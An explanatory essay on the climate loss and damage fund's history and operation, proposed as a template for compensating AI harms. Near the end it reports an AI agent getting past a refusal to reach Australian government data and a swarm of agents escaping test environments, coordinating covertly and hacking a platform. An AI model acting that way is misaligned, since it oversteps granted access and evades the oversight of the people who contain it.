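# The climate loss and damage fund as a template for compensating AI harms

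## What is loss and damage, and how did states come to agree on a fund for it?

The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage (the Fund) is a United Nations fund that helps developing countries deal with harm from climate change. States agreed to create it in November 2022 and put it into operation a year later, three decades after small island states first asked for something like it. Contributions are voluntary, and a state that contributes does not admit a legal duty to do so. Some countries caused most of climate change, while others bear much of the harm. Artificial intelligence (AI) could follow the same pattern if a few states host the companies that build and profit from it while other states lose jobs, tax revenue and exports. Whether a similar arrangement could pay states harmed by AI depends largely on the terms that rich states accepted for the Fund after decades of bargaining.

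### Loss, damage and the words for paying

Governments can prevent climate harm in two ways. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions so that the climate changes less. Adaptation means adjusting to the change that still happens, for instance by building a sea wall. Loss and damage is the harm that remains, whether or not it could have been avoided. If a storm surge tops the wall and salts the fields behind it, the ruined harvest is loss and damage. Many writers use "damage" for what money can repair, such as a road, and "loss" for what is permanently gone, such as a submerged island. Harm that has no market price, such as the loss of lives, a homeland, a culture or a species, is called non-economic loss.

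States have never agreed on an official definition of loss and damage, as the legal scholar Patrick Toussaint points out in *Loss and Damage, Climate Victims, and International Climate Law* (2023). Some take it to begin where adaptation reaches its limits, while others treat it as part of adaptation. At one conference, this disagreement nearly caused the negotiations to collapse.

Four words for payment also need keeping apart. Suppose a factory's tank leaks and ruins a neighbouring farmer's crop, worth 10,000 dollars.

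- Compensation is payment meant to leave the harmed party as well off as before the harm. Here that means 10,000 dollars.
- Liability is a legal duty to make good a harm, owed by an identified party. A court finds that the factory owner must answer for the leak and orders the owner to pay.
- A solidarity payment is money given to help a harmed party without admitting any duty to pay. The villagers, factory owner included, collect 2,000 dollars for the farmer, and nobody concedes owing a cent.
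- Insurance spreads a risk in advance. The farmer has paid 150 dollars a year into a crop scheme, which pays out after a ruined harvest whoever ruined it.

The island states first proposed a scheme they called insurance but intended as compensation, with a formula taken from a liability treaty. The current Fund instead makes payments as a form of solidarity.

### The convention and its blocs

States negotiated over loss and damage under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Its parties meet once a year in a Conference of the Parties, or COP, so COP27 is the twenty-seventh meeting. They decide by consensus, so a few determined states can hold up a decision, and delegates can spend a night arguing over a single preposition.

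The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), which formed in 1990 and now has 39 members, has pushed the issue of loss and damage from the start. The least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest states, joined later. Both groups negotiate within the G77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries. The developed countries, above all the United States and the members of the European Union, are on the other side. According to Carbon Brief's *COP27* (2022), a climate news site's account of that conference, only states that belonged to the OECD, the club of rich economies, in 1992 are obliged to provide climate finance. Every country that counted as developing in 1992, including China, may receive it.

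### The insurance pool of 1991

In December 1991, while governments were still drafting the convention, Vanuatu submitted a proposal on behalf of AOSIS. The alliance's chairman was Robert Van Lierop, a US civil rights lawyer whom Vanuatu had recruited as its UN ambassador. Michael Wilford, a maritime and insurance lawyer, seems to have done most of the drafting. *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* (AOSIS, 1991) proposed a climate fund to pay for countering the effects of climate change, and a separate International Insurance Pool to "compensate" small island and low-lying coastal developing countries for loss and damage from rising seas. Only industrialised countries would pay into the pool, and their contributions would be mandatory.

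Each country's share followed from a formula. Let $T$ be the total that the industrialised countries owe, set as an agreed percentage of their combined gross national product. Let $G_i$ be country $i$'s gross national product in the previous year, and $E_i$ its carbon dioxide emissions in that year. Country $i$ then pays

$$C_i = T\left(\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{G_i}{\sum_j G_j} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{E_i}{\sum_j E_j}\right)$$

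where the sums run over all the industrialised countries. A country with 20 percent of the group's income and 30 percent of its emissions would pay 25 percent of the bill.

AOSIS said it modeled its formula on the 1963 Brussels Supplementary Convention, a treaty on compensation for nuclear accidents. Article 12 of that treaty, as amended up to 1982, divides the states' joint contribution half by gross national product and half by the thermal power of the reactors on each state's territory (Centre for International Law, *1963 Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention of 29th July 1960*, 1963). AOSIS replaced reactor power with carbon dioxide emissions. In both versions, one half of the formula tracks ability to pay and the other tracks how much of the risky activity a country hosts. The nuclear treaty's states have since changed the weights to 35 percent for gross domestic product and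 65 percent for nuclear capacity (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency).

The islands copied only part of the nuclear treaty, which provides money in three layers. The liable operator's insurance pays first, up to a limit of at least 5 million Special Drawing Rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account). The state where the reactor stands then covers the damage up to 175 million. Above that, all the parties share the cost according to the formula, up to 300 million. AOSIS adopted only this shared layer, so its formula, though taken from liability law, doesn't require anyone to be held responsible for a particular loss.

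The emissions half of the formula counted only one year's emissions, although Carbon Brief's Josh Gabbatiss writes in *Timeline* (2022) that countries would have paid according to their historical responsibility. A country that had burned coal for a century and then stopped would have owed nothing under that half.

The conditions for payment favoured the contributors. Contributions would begin no sooner than ten years after the convention entered into force, and only if the seas were rising at an agreed rate. If they were not, the parties would look again every five years. A claimant also had to show that the sea had risen by an agreed amount at its own coast. These thresholds took the place of the proof of causation required in a lawsuit. AOSIS conceded that it might not yet be possible to tie hurricanes or coral bleaching conclusively to global warming, so it limited the core of the scheme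 to sea-level rise, which tide gauges can measure. The administrators would refuse or reduce claims for losses that a country could reasonably have avoided, taking into account whether it could have afforded to do so. If valid claims exceeded the pool, every claimant would receive less. The scheme also covered non-economic loss, because an island with almost no economy is still a homeland, but the method for valuing such loss was still to be agreed.

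Under the AOSIS proposal, developed states would have paid later, possibly much later, and could have reduced the amount by cutting emissions. They still refused. The proposal "wasn't received favourably at all by the bigger countries", Van Lierop recalled in *The Carbon Brief Interview* (2023). The lead US negotiator, Robert Reinstein, summed up his government's position on the whole convention as "No on targets, no on money". The pool stayed in the drafts for two negotiating sessions and was then dropped. The islands got the word "insurance" in a list of things to consider in Article 4.8 of the convention.

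### Doha and Warsaw

Little happened for fifteen years, until the words "loss and damage" first entered a negotiated text at Bali in 2007. A year later AOSIS proposed a mechanism that combined insurance, risk management and compensation, and again asked developed countries to pay for it. Those countries were happy to discuss insurance and risk management but avoided compensation. Daniel Bodansky, a former climate coordinator at the US State Department, explained to Gabbatiss that "countries aren't going to participate" if the climate regime looks backward and assigns blame. At Cancún in 2010 the two sides settled on a two-year work programme that covered insurance and rehabilitation but not compensation.

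In 2012, the Bangladeshi scientist Saleemul Huq gathered negotiators from the least developed countries in Dhaka, where they concluded that loss and damage concerned them as much as it did the island states. At the Doha conference later that year, the G77, which had failed to agree on a position the year before, backed an international mechanism as one bloc. Developed states conceded that the parties would set up "institutional arrangements, such as an international mechanism" at the next conference, but conceded nothing yet about what the arrangements would do or who would finance them.

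The next conference met in Warsaw in November 2013, just as Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines. Developing countries wanted loss and damage to be a third pillar of the convention, alongside mitigation and adaptation. The United States wanted it under the Cancún Adaptation Framework because it feared the financial and legal consequences of a third pillar. At one point the G77's negotiators walked out of the talks, and hundreds of campaigners walked out of the conference the next day.

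On the last Saturday, Fiji, speaking for the G77 and China, accepted the whole final draft except the word "under", as Zhenyan Zhu reported four days later in *COP 19 establishes Warsaw international mechanism for loss and damage*. Negotiators then huddled for an hour around Sai Navoti of Fiji and Todd Stern of the United States. Stern kept "under", while Navoti got a 2016 review that would cover the new body's structure and mandate, and a new sentence in the preamble acknowledging that loss and damage "in some cases involves more than" what adaptation can reduce. The previous day's draft, UNFCCC's *Warsaw international mechanism for loss and damage associated with climate change impacts* (2013), contains neither the sentence nor the wider review.

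The parties gave the new body, the Warsaw Mechanism, three functions:

1. improving knowledge of how to manage the risks of loss and damage;
2. strengthening dialogue and coordination among the organisations that work on it;
3. enhancing "action and support, including finance, technology and capacity-building".

Developing countries had fought for the third. But the parties only asked developed countries to provide finance under earlier decisions, and the Mechanism received no money of its own to pay out.

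### Paris, Madrid and Glasgow

The negotiating text for the 2015 Paris Agreement had two options on loss and damage. The developing countries' version provided for liability and compensation, while the version from the United States and its allies left the subject out. John Kerry, then US secretary of state, said his side was not against loss and damage so long as the text created no "legal remedy", because Congress would never accept one.

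Developing countries got an article on loss and damage, Article 8, separate from adaptation. In exchange, developed countries got a sentence in the accompanying decision saying that Article 8 provides no basis for liability or compensation. Kaveh Guilanpour, who has negotiated for both the EU and AOSIS, told Gabbatiss that explicitly mentioning liability and compensation would have kept the United States out of the agreement, and that many other governments shared its view and hid behind it. According to the text on the legal reference site Lewik, parties to Article 8 "should enhance understanding, action and support" on loss and damage "on a cooperative and facilitative basis", a phrase negotiators used again seven years later.

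There was still no new money. At Madrid in 2019, the parties could not even agree on who governed the Warsaw Mechanism, as a footnote in the draft decision records (UNFCCC, 2019). They did create the Santiago Network, which is meant to connect developing countries with organisations that can give them technical help. It was little more than a website until 2022, when the parties agreed on an advisory board and a secretariat for it.

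At the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, the G77 and China asked for a loss and damage finance facility, which the United States and the EU opposed. The countries behind the request were home to six in every seven of the world's people, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. On the last scheduled day, the G77 circulated a fallback text that would only have started a process to develop "a facility, fund or other financial arrangements", according to Third World Resurgence. The summit did not adopt that proposal either, and instead set up the Glasgow Dialogue, a series of discussions about funding that would run until June 2024.

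### The bargain at COP27

In the summer of 2022, record monsoon rains put a third of Pakistan under water. Pakistan has contributed less than 1 percent of global carbon emissions, according to Grist, and that year it chaired the G77 group of developing countries. When the climate talks opened at Sharm el-Sheikh in November, the parties first argued over the agenda for more than 48 hours. Developing countries won a formal item on funding for loss and damage, the first at the talks. In return, the Egyptian presidency read out an understanding that the outcome would rest on "cooperation and facilitation" and would not involve liability or compensation. The G77 had set aside the legal claim before the substantive talks began.

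States still disagreed about timing and form. The G77 wanted to create a fund immediately and settle the details later. Its draft decision, *Matters Related to Funding Arrangements for Responding to Loss and Damage* (2022), cited "common but differentiated responsibilities", the convention's principle that all states share responsibility but have different obligations. Developed countries proposed to keep talking until 2024. Meanwhile, they offered what the EU called a "mosaic" of other help, such as insurance schemes, early storm warnings and reform of the development banks. Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, replied that the choice between a fund and these measures was "not either/or".

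The EU's climate chief, Frans Timmermans, said on the second Wednesday of the conference that the bloc could consider a fund, and he made a formal offer a day later. The EU attached three conditions. Payments should go to the "most vulnerable" countries, the donors should include large emerging economies such as China, and the parties should commit to stronger emission cuts, with a global peak by 2025. Some delegates suspected that the EU was trying to split the G77, which did come under strain. The prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda, which then chaired AOSIS, suggested that China and India ought to pay, and the alliance's own lead negotiator had to explain that this was not its position. China's envoy, Xie Zhenhua, said that his country already gave such help but had no obligation to. The G77 nevertheless stayed together, and the United States, by then nearly alone, dropped its opposition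 to a fund early on Saturday.

The parties adopted the result on Sunday 20 November. In UNFCCC's *Funding arrangements for responding to loss and damage* (2022), they decided to establish "a fund for responding to loss and damage" for developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable" to climate change. That phrase comes from the 1992 convention. It avoids the EU's "most vulnerable", and no government could read it as excluding its own country. The parties mentioned a "wide variety of sources" of funding, which allowed for contributions from China without naming it. They also repeated a line from Glasgow that urges developed countries, along with development banks, charities and private donors, to give more for loss and damage activities in general, but that line does not mention the new fund. The EU got almost nothing on emissions, as the parties did not agree to a peak by 2025 or a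 phase-down of oil and gas.

The decision left open how much money the fund would hold, who would pay into it and which institution would host it. The parties referred these questions to a Transitional Committee of 24 members, 10 from developed countries and 14 from developing countries, which had a year to produce recommendations by consensus.

### Why developed states accepted a fund in 2022

The developed states still refused to accept liability, the point that had mattered most to them since 1991. Kerry, by then the US climate envoy, said at the end of the first week that a fund resting on compensation was "just not happening", and the fund was not set up on that basis. The EU's negotiator Jacob Werksman said that Europe would support vulnerable countries because it thought this right, and not "under a legal theory of compensation or reparations". With liability excluded, the developed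 states were being asked for a voluntary fund of no stated size, which was much easier to grant than the 1991 pool with its compulsory shares.

But the Paris clause had already settled the question of liability in 2015, and the same governments still rejected a facility at Glasgow six years later, so something else must have changed after Glasgow. One factor was embarrassment. After the floods in Pakistan and a drought in East Africa, the Glasgow refusal looked like a refusal to help disaster victims, and Carbon Brief found that developed countries arrived in Egypt on the defensive. The G77 also stayed united in making the fund its condition for a successful conference. Once the EU had broken ranks, the United States risked wrecking the summit by itself.

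The EU had mixed motives for offering a fund. Timmermans said that existing channels would work faster, and that he was offering one only because developing countries were "so attached" to the idea. He hoped to get emission cuts in return. Agreement was also easier because nobody had to promise money that week.

It is hard to say how much each of these mattered, because most of the evidence comes from people with an interest in claiming credit. Scientific American's *COP27 Summit Yields 'Historic Win' for Climate Reparations* reports that Timmermans told reporters the European offer "led to an opening", while the campaigner Harjeet Singh credited pressure from outside the negotiations. The order of events is better documented. The liability disclaimer came first, then the European offer, and the United States gave way last. This suggests that the disclaimer made a fund possible and that the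 politics of the two-week summit determined when it was agreed.

### The Transitional Committee and COP28

The committee spent 2023 on the questions that the parties had put off. Its fourth meeting, in October, was meant to be its last but ended without agreement, as its co-chairs admitted in UNFCCC's *Scenario note by the Co-Chairs of the Transitional Committee* (2023). The incoming COP28 presidency hastily convened a fifth meeting in Abu Dhabi on 3 and 4 November. The fullest account of that meeting is the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Compromise Transitional Committee Outcome Falls Short of Expectations and Climate Justice*. The German foundation sympathises with the developing countries, which may affect its judgements, but it quotes the successive drafts closely.

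Developing countries wanted the fund to be a free-standing institution. Developed countries wanted the World Bank to host it, and the United States treated this as non-negotiable. Opponents objected that rich shareholders hold most of the Bank's votes, and that the Bank could charge between 17 and 24 percent on top of the secretariat's running expenses. On the first morning in Abu Dhabi, the member from Bhutan, speaking for all the developing countries, said they could accept the Bank for an interim period with a fixed end. They got a four-year interim period and 11 conditions that the Bank must meet, but no fixed end. If an independent review finds that the Bank has met the conditions, the parties will invite it to continue as host.

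Developing countries did better on eligibility. Under the conditions, the Fund sets its own criteria, all developing countries can apply to it directly, and states that are not members of the World Bank, such as Cuba, need no waiver from the Bank's directors. The Fund's stated purpose is still to help the "particularly vulnerable", but the committee did not rank countries by vulnerability. It left the Fund's future board to decide how to share out the money, a question that could have divided developing countries.

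The hardest dispute was over who should contribute. Developing countries wanted the text to say that developed states must pay because of their historical responsibility. US negotiators tried to remove every mention of developed countries as payers. An early draft said the Fund would handle at least 100 billion dollars a year, but that line was in square brackets, which the UN uses for wording not yet agreed, and it was later dropped. The final text urges developed countries "to continue to provide support" and encourages others to do so, "on a voluntary basis". The two sides soon disagreed about whether those last words, which sit between commas, apply to both groups or only to the second, and a footnote allows each side to keep its own reading.

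Late on the second evening, the co-chairs presented all this as a package to be accepted or rejected as a whole. After they declared it adopted, the US member objected that she had not joined any consensus and asked for the contested wording to be put back in brackets. The Finnish co-chair, Outi Honkatukia, replied, "Once we start bracketing, that doesn't stop", according to Carbon Brief. Within weeks, US officials indicated that they could accept the package, on their understanding that every contribution was voluntary.

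On 30 November 2023, the first day of COP28 in Dubai, the parties adopted the committee's recommendations without reopening them and put the Fund into operation. The decision, which appears in UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage and guidance to the Fund* (2026), lists offers worth 792 million dollars, including 661 million for the Fund itself. The offers all came from developed countries except for that of the host, the United Arab Emirates, which has no obligation to pay under the convention. In the preamble, the parties recalled their understanding from Sharm el-Sheikh that the arrangements "do not involve liability or compensation".

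## How does the Fund work, and what has it paid?

By early December 2026, three years after the parties put it into operation, the Fund had not paid any country. It had a board, a staff, several hundred million dollars and 176 pending requests. Countries were still waiting partly because the money covered only a fraction of what they had asked for, and partly because of the steps between a request and a payment.

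### Who runs the Fund

A board of 26 members runs the Fund, 12 from developed countries and 14 from developing ones. Of the 14 seats for developing countries, Africa, the Asia-Pacific region, and Latin America and the Caribbean have three each, the small island states and the least developed countries have two each, and one goes to a country outside these groups. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates count as developing countries and hold two of the Asia-Pacific seats. The membership list of October 2025, in an addendum to UNFCCC's *Report of the Board of the Fund* (2025), includes no American, although US negotiators did much to shape the Fund's terms. Developing countries have the majority, but the board, like the COP, tries to decide by consensus.

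The board reports every year to the COP, which guides it on policies, priorities and eligibility. The board itself decides which requests to fund.

During the four-year interim period, the World Bank holds the Fund's contributions as trustee and houses its secretariat as host. Under the COP decisions that the UNFCCC has compiled, the Fund also acts through the Bank's legal personality. The board's host country, the Philippines, gave the board its own legal personality so that it could sign agreements with the Bank. By its first meeting of 2027, the board must launch an independent assessment of the Bank's performance as host.

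The secretariat reviews requests and prepares the board's decisions. Its executive director, Ibrahima Cheikh Diong, began a four-year term in November 2024, according to UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*. The secretariat took over fully from an interim team in October 2025.

### From request to payment

In April 2025 the board met in Barbados and created a start-up phase, officially called the Barbados Implementation Modalities, with 250 million dollars in grants for 2025 and 2026. Members from rich countries had pushed the amount down from around 300 million dollars, according to Eco-Business' *Concerns emerge over scaled down loss and damage fund*.

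The Fund, whose official abbreviation is FRLD, set out the rules in a slide presentation, FRLD's *Overview of the Barbados Implementation Modalities* (2026). A country can ask for between 5 and 20 million dollars per request. At least half of the money must go to small island states and least developed countries. As the parties agreed in 2023, any developing country may apply. The Fund divides the path from idea to finished project into 11 steps, which come down to six:

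1. A government prepares a request and submits it while a call is open. The first call ran from 15 December 2025 to 15 June 2026.
2. The secretariat checks that the request is complete and reviews it.
3. The country responds to the review.
4. The secretariat presents the request to the board for approval.
5. The two sides sign a legal agreement.
6. The country carries out the project and closes it.

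The money can take one of three routes. It can go straight into the national budget, which no other multilateral climate fund had offered. It can go into the budget in partnership with an organisation whose standards match those of a development bank. Or it can go through an organisation, such as Nepal's Alternative Energy Promotion Centre, that one of three older climate funds has already accredited. The board finished the rules for payments straight to governments only at its April 2026 meeting in Zambia, more than four months into the call, according to Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action*.

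### The dispute with the World Bank

The board and the Bank disagree over a test called functional equivalency. A recipient passes if its own rules protect money, people and the environment about as well as a development bank's rules would, even if they work differently. For instance, a finance ministry might rely on the national auditor where the Bank would hire an outside firm.

Under the Trustee Agreement between the two, the board designs the process for judging this, but the Bank can refuse it because the process must be "satisfactory to the Trustee". In the Fund's founding rules, the parties had called for simplified, fast-tracked screening. The board adopted its approach in October 2025 and April 2026. Citing unnamed sources, Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction over World Bank Role* that the Bank disagrees with this approach, partly because the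 Bank finds the assessment not explicit enough.

The disagreement surfaced at the board's July 2026 meeting, over a small programme that helps countries prepare their requests, for which the board had set aside $7.5 million. Under the draft rules, the Bank would sign the funding agreements. Richard Sherman, the South African member, pointed out that the board would then have to declare each recipient functionally equivalent before the Bank could sign, and the Bank's representatives nodded. He described an alternative that would avoid this test by having the board's co-chairs sign. The EU and French members objected, and the co-chair suspended the item. Sherman said the board was "at a crisis point" if it could not settle the matter.

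The same question affects the main grants, because the draft applied one signing arrangement to both. If the Bank has to sign, it can decline until it accepts that the recipient has passed the test, so a country could have a grant approved but not receive the money.

This account comes mostly from one side. Hong writes for Third World Network, which advocates for developing countries' positions, and spoke at the same meeting on behalf of environmental groups. The board discussed its agreements with the Bank behind closed doors, so outsiders know the Bank's reasons only second-hand. One reason is probably that the Fund acts through the Bank's legal personality, which gives the Bank an interest in where the money goes. Developed countries insisted on the Bank as host in 2023, and that choice contributed to this delay.

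### What is in the accounts

Published figures for the money in the Fund range from 321 million to 474 million dollars, mostly because they are from different dates. UNFCCC's *Report of the Board of the Fund* (2025) and its addendum give the board's figures for 2025, and Palmuu's *Loss & Damage Fund* (2026) gives the trustee's figures for July 2026.

| Date | Pledged (million US dollars) | In the Fund (million US dollars) | Source |
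|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | almost 800 | 321 paid in | Eco-Business |
| 27 June 2025 | 788.8 | 361.0 paid in | UNFCCC |
| 23 September 2025 | 790.2 | 397.7 paid in | UNFCCC |
| 22 November 2025 | 817.0 | no figure | UNFCCC |
| 7 July 2026 | no figure | 474 available | Palmuu |

The pledge total had probably changed little by July 2026, when a campaigner told the board that pledges would have to rise 239 percent to reach 2.8 billion dollars. That implies a total of about 826 million dollars.

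The figures also count different things. A pledge is only an announcement. The donor then signs a contribution agreement and later pays, often over several years. In July 2026, donors had not signed agreements for 196.6 million dollars of their pledges, and had signed for another 128.3 million but not yet paid it. That leaves roughly 500 million paid, while the Bank reported 474 million as available. Running costs and exchange-rate losses, which Sherman put at 6 million, probably explain most of the gap.

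The 474 million includes 26.7 million in promissory notes, which are written promises to pay on request. The Bank's representative called them "good as cash". Sherman was less sure, and alluded to the United Kingdom, which pays mostly in such notes and had earlier that year halved its pledge to the Green Climate Fund, an older UN fund. The trust fund's receipts slightly understate what donors have given, because Japan paid part of its pledge through the UNFCCC, according to FRLD's *Status of resources report of the Trustee*.

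By July the board had set aside 277.5 million of the 474 million: 250 million for start-up grants, 20 million for the fees of the bodies that oversee the projects, and the 7.5 million for helping countries prepare. This left 196.5 million for new decisions. The trustee expected another 48 million in 2026, 55 million in 2027 and 26 million in 2028. The total of those sums almost exactly matches the signed but unpaid contributions, so the unsigned pledges apparently had no payment dates. The board's co-chairs warned in a paper that the Fund might exhaust its capital by the end of 2027. Its first replenishment, a round in which donors make new pledges, is due to start that year.

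Countries had submitted 176 requests by 29 June 2026. The requests totaled 2.8 billion dollars, 11 times the initial 250 million, and averaged 15.9 million each.

### The board meeting of July 2026

The board had its first chance to approve grants when it met in Manila on 8 July. The secretariat had finished processing four requests, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, for projects worth 77.4 million dollars in total. The board did not consider them, citing in its decision "the need for the fair and equal treatment" of every request under review.

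The Fund does not have enough money for everyone who qualifies, so whoever comes before the board first has the best chance. The member from the Cook Islands worried that the process was becoming first come, first served. Ali Tauqeer Sheikh of Pakistan argued that a request filed just before the June deadline deserved the same treatment as one filed in April.

Members agreed behind closed doors on how to proceed. They asked the secretariat to bring the next meeting a "starter package" of requests to test different kinds of project and different ways of delivering the money. They allocated another 100 million dollars, 92 million for grants and 8 million for fees. They moved the next meeting from 7–9 October to 15–18 December 2026 because the secretariat had so much left to review. According to Hong, members from developed countries had wanted to leave the first approvals to the meeting after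 that. They also rejected a pledging event in 2026.

The extra allocation raised the grant money for the start-up phase to 342 million dollars, enough for about 21 of the 176 requests at the average request size. The allocation left 96.5 million dollars for anything else. Ruleta Camacho-Thomas of Antigua and Barbuda called the Fund "woefully undercapitalized" and objected that members would approve the first projects before seeing the others. Milagro Lily Matus of Belize said the answer to so many requests "cannot be to ask countries to compete against one another", though the money then available made competition hard to avoid.

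### Nepal's request

On 26 August 2026 a glacier collapsed on Langtang Lirung, a mountain in Nepal, and sent a flood down the Bhotekoshi and Trishuli rivers. The flood killed about 1,500 people, and more than 5,000 were still missing two months later, according to Daily Maverick's *Nepal to get $20m from climate fund after deadly August flood* (2026), a Reuters report. It damaged or destroyed roads, bridges, schools and 13 hydropower plants. Officials put infrastructure losses at about $2.7 billion and reconstruction costs at more than $4.7 billion.

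On 31 August, five days after the flood, Nepal's finance and environment ministers wrote to the Fund asking for urgent help with a disaster they blamed on climate change. The start-up phase had no procedure for such a request. The call for requests had closed in June, and the board was not due to meet until mid-December. On 9 September, Mishra (2026) reported in *Global backing grows for Nepal’s climate aid appeal* that more than a dozen board members had pressed for an emergency meeting. The co-chairs told Nepal that they were working with the board on a response, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Climate loss and damage fund moves to consider urgent support for Nepal* (2026). Nepal's prime minister, Balendra Shah, took the case to the UN General Assembly in September.

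The board held its first extraordinary meeting on 22 October, 57 days after the flood. It provisionally set aside 21.6 million dollars for Nepal, including 1.6 million for administrative costs. The other 20 million, the most a single request can receive under the start-up rules, was about 0.4 percent of the estimated cost of reconstruction. Some members reportedly agreed only with reservations. Awale writes in *Not the best climate for climate finance* that they did not want the decision to set a precedent for other countries' claims.

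The parties to the climate convention later wrote that the board had decided to "provisionally set aside" the money for Nepal, for "piloting" an approach in which a country may submit a new request outside the normal period. Nepal therefore still had to submit a detailed request, and the board still had to approve it. Several news reports overstated the decision. Reuters wrote that Nepal "will receive" the money, and The Kathmandu Post's headline was *Loss and damage fund approves $20 million for Nepal* (2026). CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* (2026) correctly noted that the money "still requires final approval". Five days after the meeting, The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal's historic loss and damage allocation falls short of its needs* (2026) reported that the Fund had not yet paid money to any country.

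Before the flood, Nepal had also submitted three proposals to the start-up phase. While the emergency appeal was still pending, Giri reported in *Nepal secures $20 million from Loss and Damage Fund* that the Fund had approved 20 million dollars based on these proposals. The article attributes this claim to Maheshwar Dhakal, a Nepali official and alternate member of the board. But it also says that a Nepali agency still had to answer the reviewers' comments, which the Fund's procedure requires before a request goes to the board.

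The board's record is also evidence against an earlier approval. The board approved no requests in July, and Nepal's was not among the four that the secretariat had ready. Members can make decisions between meetings, so they could in principle have approved a request in August or September. But Jamaica Observer's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million aid for Nepal* (2026), an AFP report, describes the October decision as the first time the Fund had set aside money for any country. In November, New Zealand's negotiators still spoke of the first approvals as yet to come. Most likely, one of Nepal's proposals had passed the secretariat's review with comments, and officials mistook this for a grant.

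### Rapid payment at COP31

At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, the parties took up the problem that Nepal had run into. Developing countries wanted the COP to tell the board to prepare for the next disaster. Under the first draft of the decision, the parties would have asked the board to prioritize "rapid disbursement modalities", meaning procedures for paying out quickly, and to consider "indicators and triggers" that could release money after an extreme event. Such triggers resemble the sea-level threshold in the 1991 insurance pool. China also wanted a deadline, so that the next disaster would not require another extraordinary meeting.

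Developed countries opposed giving the Fund's board guidance on rapid payment. The EU, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand initially argued that the board needed no new guidance at all, according to Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*. New Zealand said guidance would be "premature" before the board had approved its first requests. The EU said that singling out rapid payment amounted to "micro-managing" the board. The talks' two co-chairs, from Austria and Fiji, then removed every explicit mention of rapid payment because the parties' positions were too far apart. The least developed countries, a group of Latin American states, the Philippines and Colombia expressed concern.

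In the adopted text, the parties only encourage the board to draw lessons from the start-up phase, including from "its response in the context of the first extraordinary Board meeting". They had been more direct a year earlier, at COP30 in Belém, when they wrote that they looked forward to the board's work on a long-term model, "including consideration of rapid disbursement modalities". That item is still on the board's workplan for 2026, so it can go ahead without new instructions. Developing countries failed to get the work prioritized or a deadline set for it. Until the board acts on its own, a country struck by a disaster outside an open call will have to lobby for a special meeting, as Nepal did.

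### How much the Fund's newness explains

Campaigners saw the Nepal decision as proof that the Fund is too small and too slow. Oil Change International's *Response to UN Climate Fund Decision on Nepal Flood Recovery* (2026) called it "welcome" but "long overdue". Fill The Fund's *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026) described the 20 million dollars as "a fraction of the need" and called for a permanent rapid-response channel.

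The Fund's defenders answer that it is a new institution still trying out its rules. The board said it created the start-up phase for "testing, learning and refining" how the Fund operates. Camila Minerva Rodriguez Tavarez, the board's Dominican co-chair, called the Nepal decision "truly historic" and thanked members for letting the board act promptly, according to The New Indian Express's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal* (2026). Manjeet Dhakal, a Nepali adviser to the chair of the least developed countries, told Awale that the grant was symbolic but mattered as a precedent, which some board members had hoped to avoid setting.

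The defenders are partly right about speed. The secretariat has worked at full strength only since October 2025, and it received 176 requests in the first six months in which anyone could apply. Taking another six months to bring the first of them to a vote is slow but not scandalous. Their defense is weaker for emergencies. The extraordinary meeting took place seven weeks after Nepal's letter, and it granted only permission to apply. The dispute with the Bank comes from a clause in the Trustee Agreement, not from inexperience, and could delay payments for as long as the clause remains in force.

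The Fund's newness explains much less about its size. Donors decide how much to give, so a more experienced secretariat would not have more to hand out. If donors paid everything they had pledged by November 2025, the Fund could meet about 29 percent of the requests it had received by June 2026. Rebuilding after the flood in Nepal would alone cost nearly six times the total pledged.

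## Which losses from AI could a state claim for?

Nepal appealed to the Fund after a flood with a known date, location and repair costs. Some losses from AI would be as easy to describe, such as those from a cyberattack that shut down a hospital network. Others would resemble the slow decline of an industry, which can't be traced to a particular day. Anyone designing a fund for AI would have to decide which losses it covers, and that choice would largely determine how much money it needs and what proof it can require.

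### Four classes of loss

The losses a state might claim for differ in size, in speed and in whether the state survives them. They fall into four rough classes:

- An incident is a single accident or cyberattack with identifiable victims. The damage is usually small beside the state's budget.
- AI disruption is the gradual loss of jobs, tax revenue, exports or public services. It may take years to show and can grow large, but the state survives it.
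- A systemic shock is a sudden failure of finance or infrastructure, such as a market crash or a collapse of the power grid. It does great damage within days, and the state survives, often with help from abroad.
- A catastrophe-level loss is a loss of life or of working institutions so large that the victims cannot be restored or no payer could cover it.

States have already suffered AI incidents. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) belonging to the American company OpenAI accessed data behind the public website where Australia publishes its health statistics. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press report, the agent found its own way in after being refused some information. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, in an email to a department's generic address. The government said the agent saw only totals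 for health spending and drug subsidies, not personal information. Officials closed the portal, moved the data to safer systems and opened an inquiry. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the inquiry would consider criminal charges, but the report mentions no demand for money.

If Australia did want money, it would hardly need a fund, because it knows when the incident happened, the cost was modest, and a company admits that its models "took actions we did not intend".

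According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A systemic shock would be a much larger event of this kind. For example, a similar attack on a country's payment system could stop wage payments and imports within a day.

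### Complexity and response time

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) sorts cross-border risks with a grid from the political scientist Louis Pauly. One axis is complexity, roughly how hard it is to say who lost what, where and through whom. The other is how long an effective response takes. Each of the grid's four boxes has its own usual way of paying for losses.

| | Quick response | Response over years |
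|---|---|---|
| **Low complexity** | Harm to clear victims that an insurer can price, such as a firm's losses from a chatbot's false answers. Private insurance pays. | A nuclear reactor accident. Private insurance pays first, with states behind it. |
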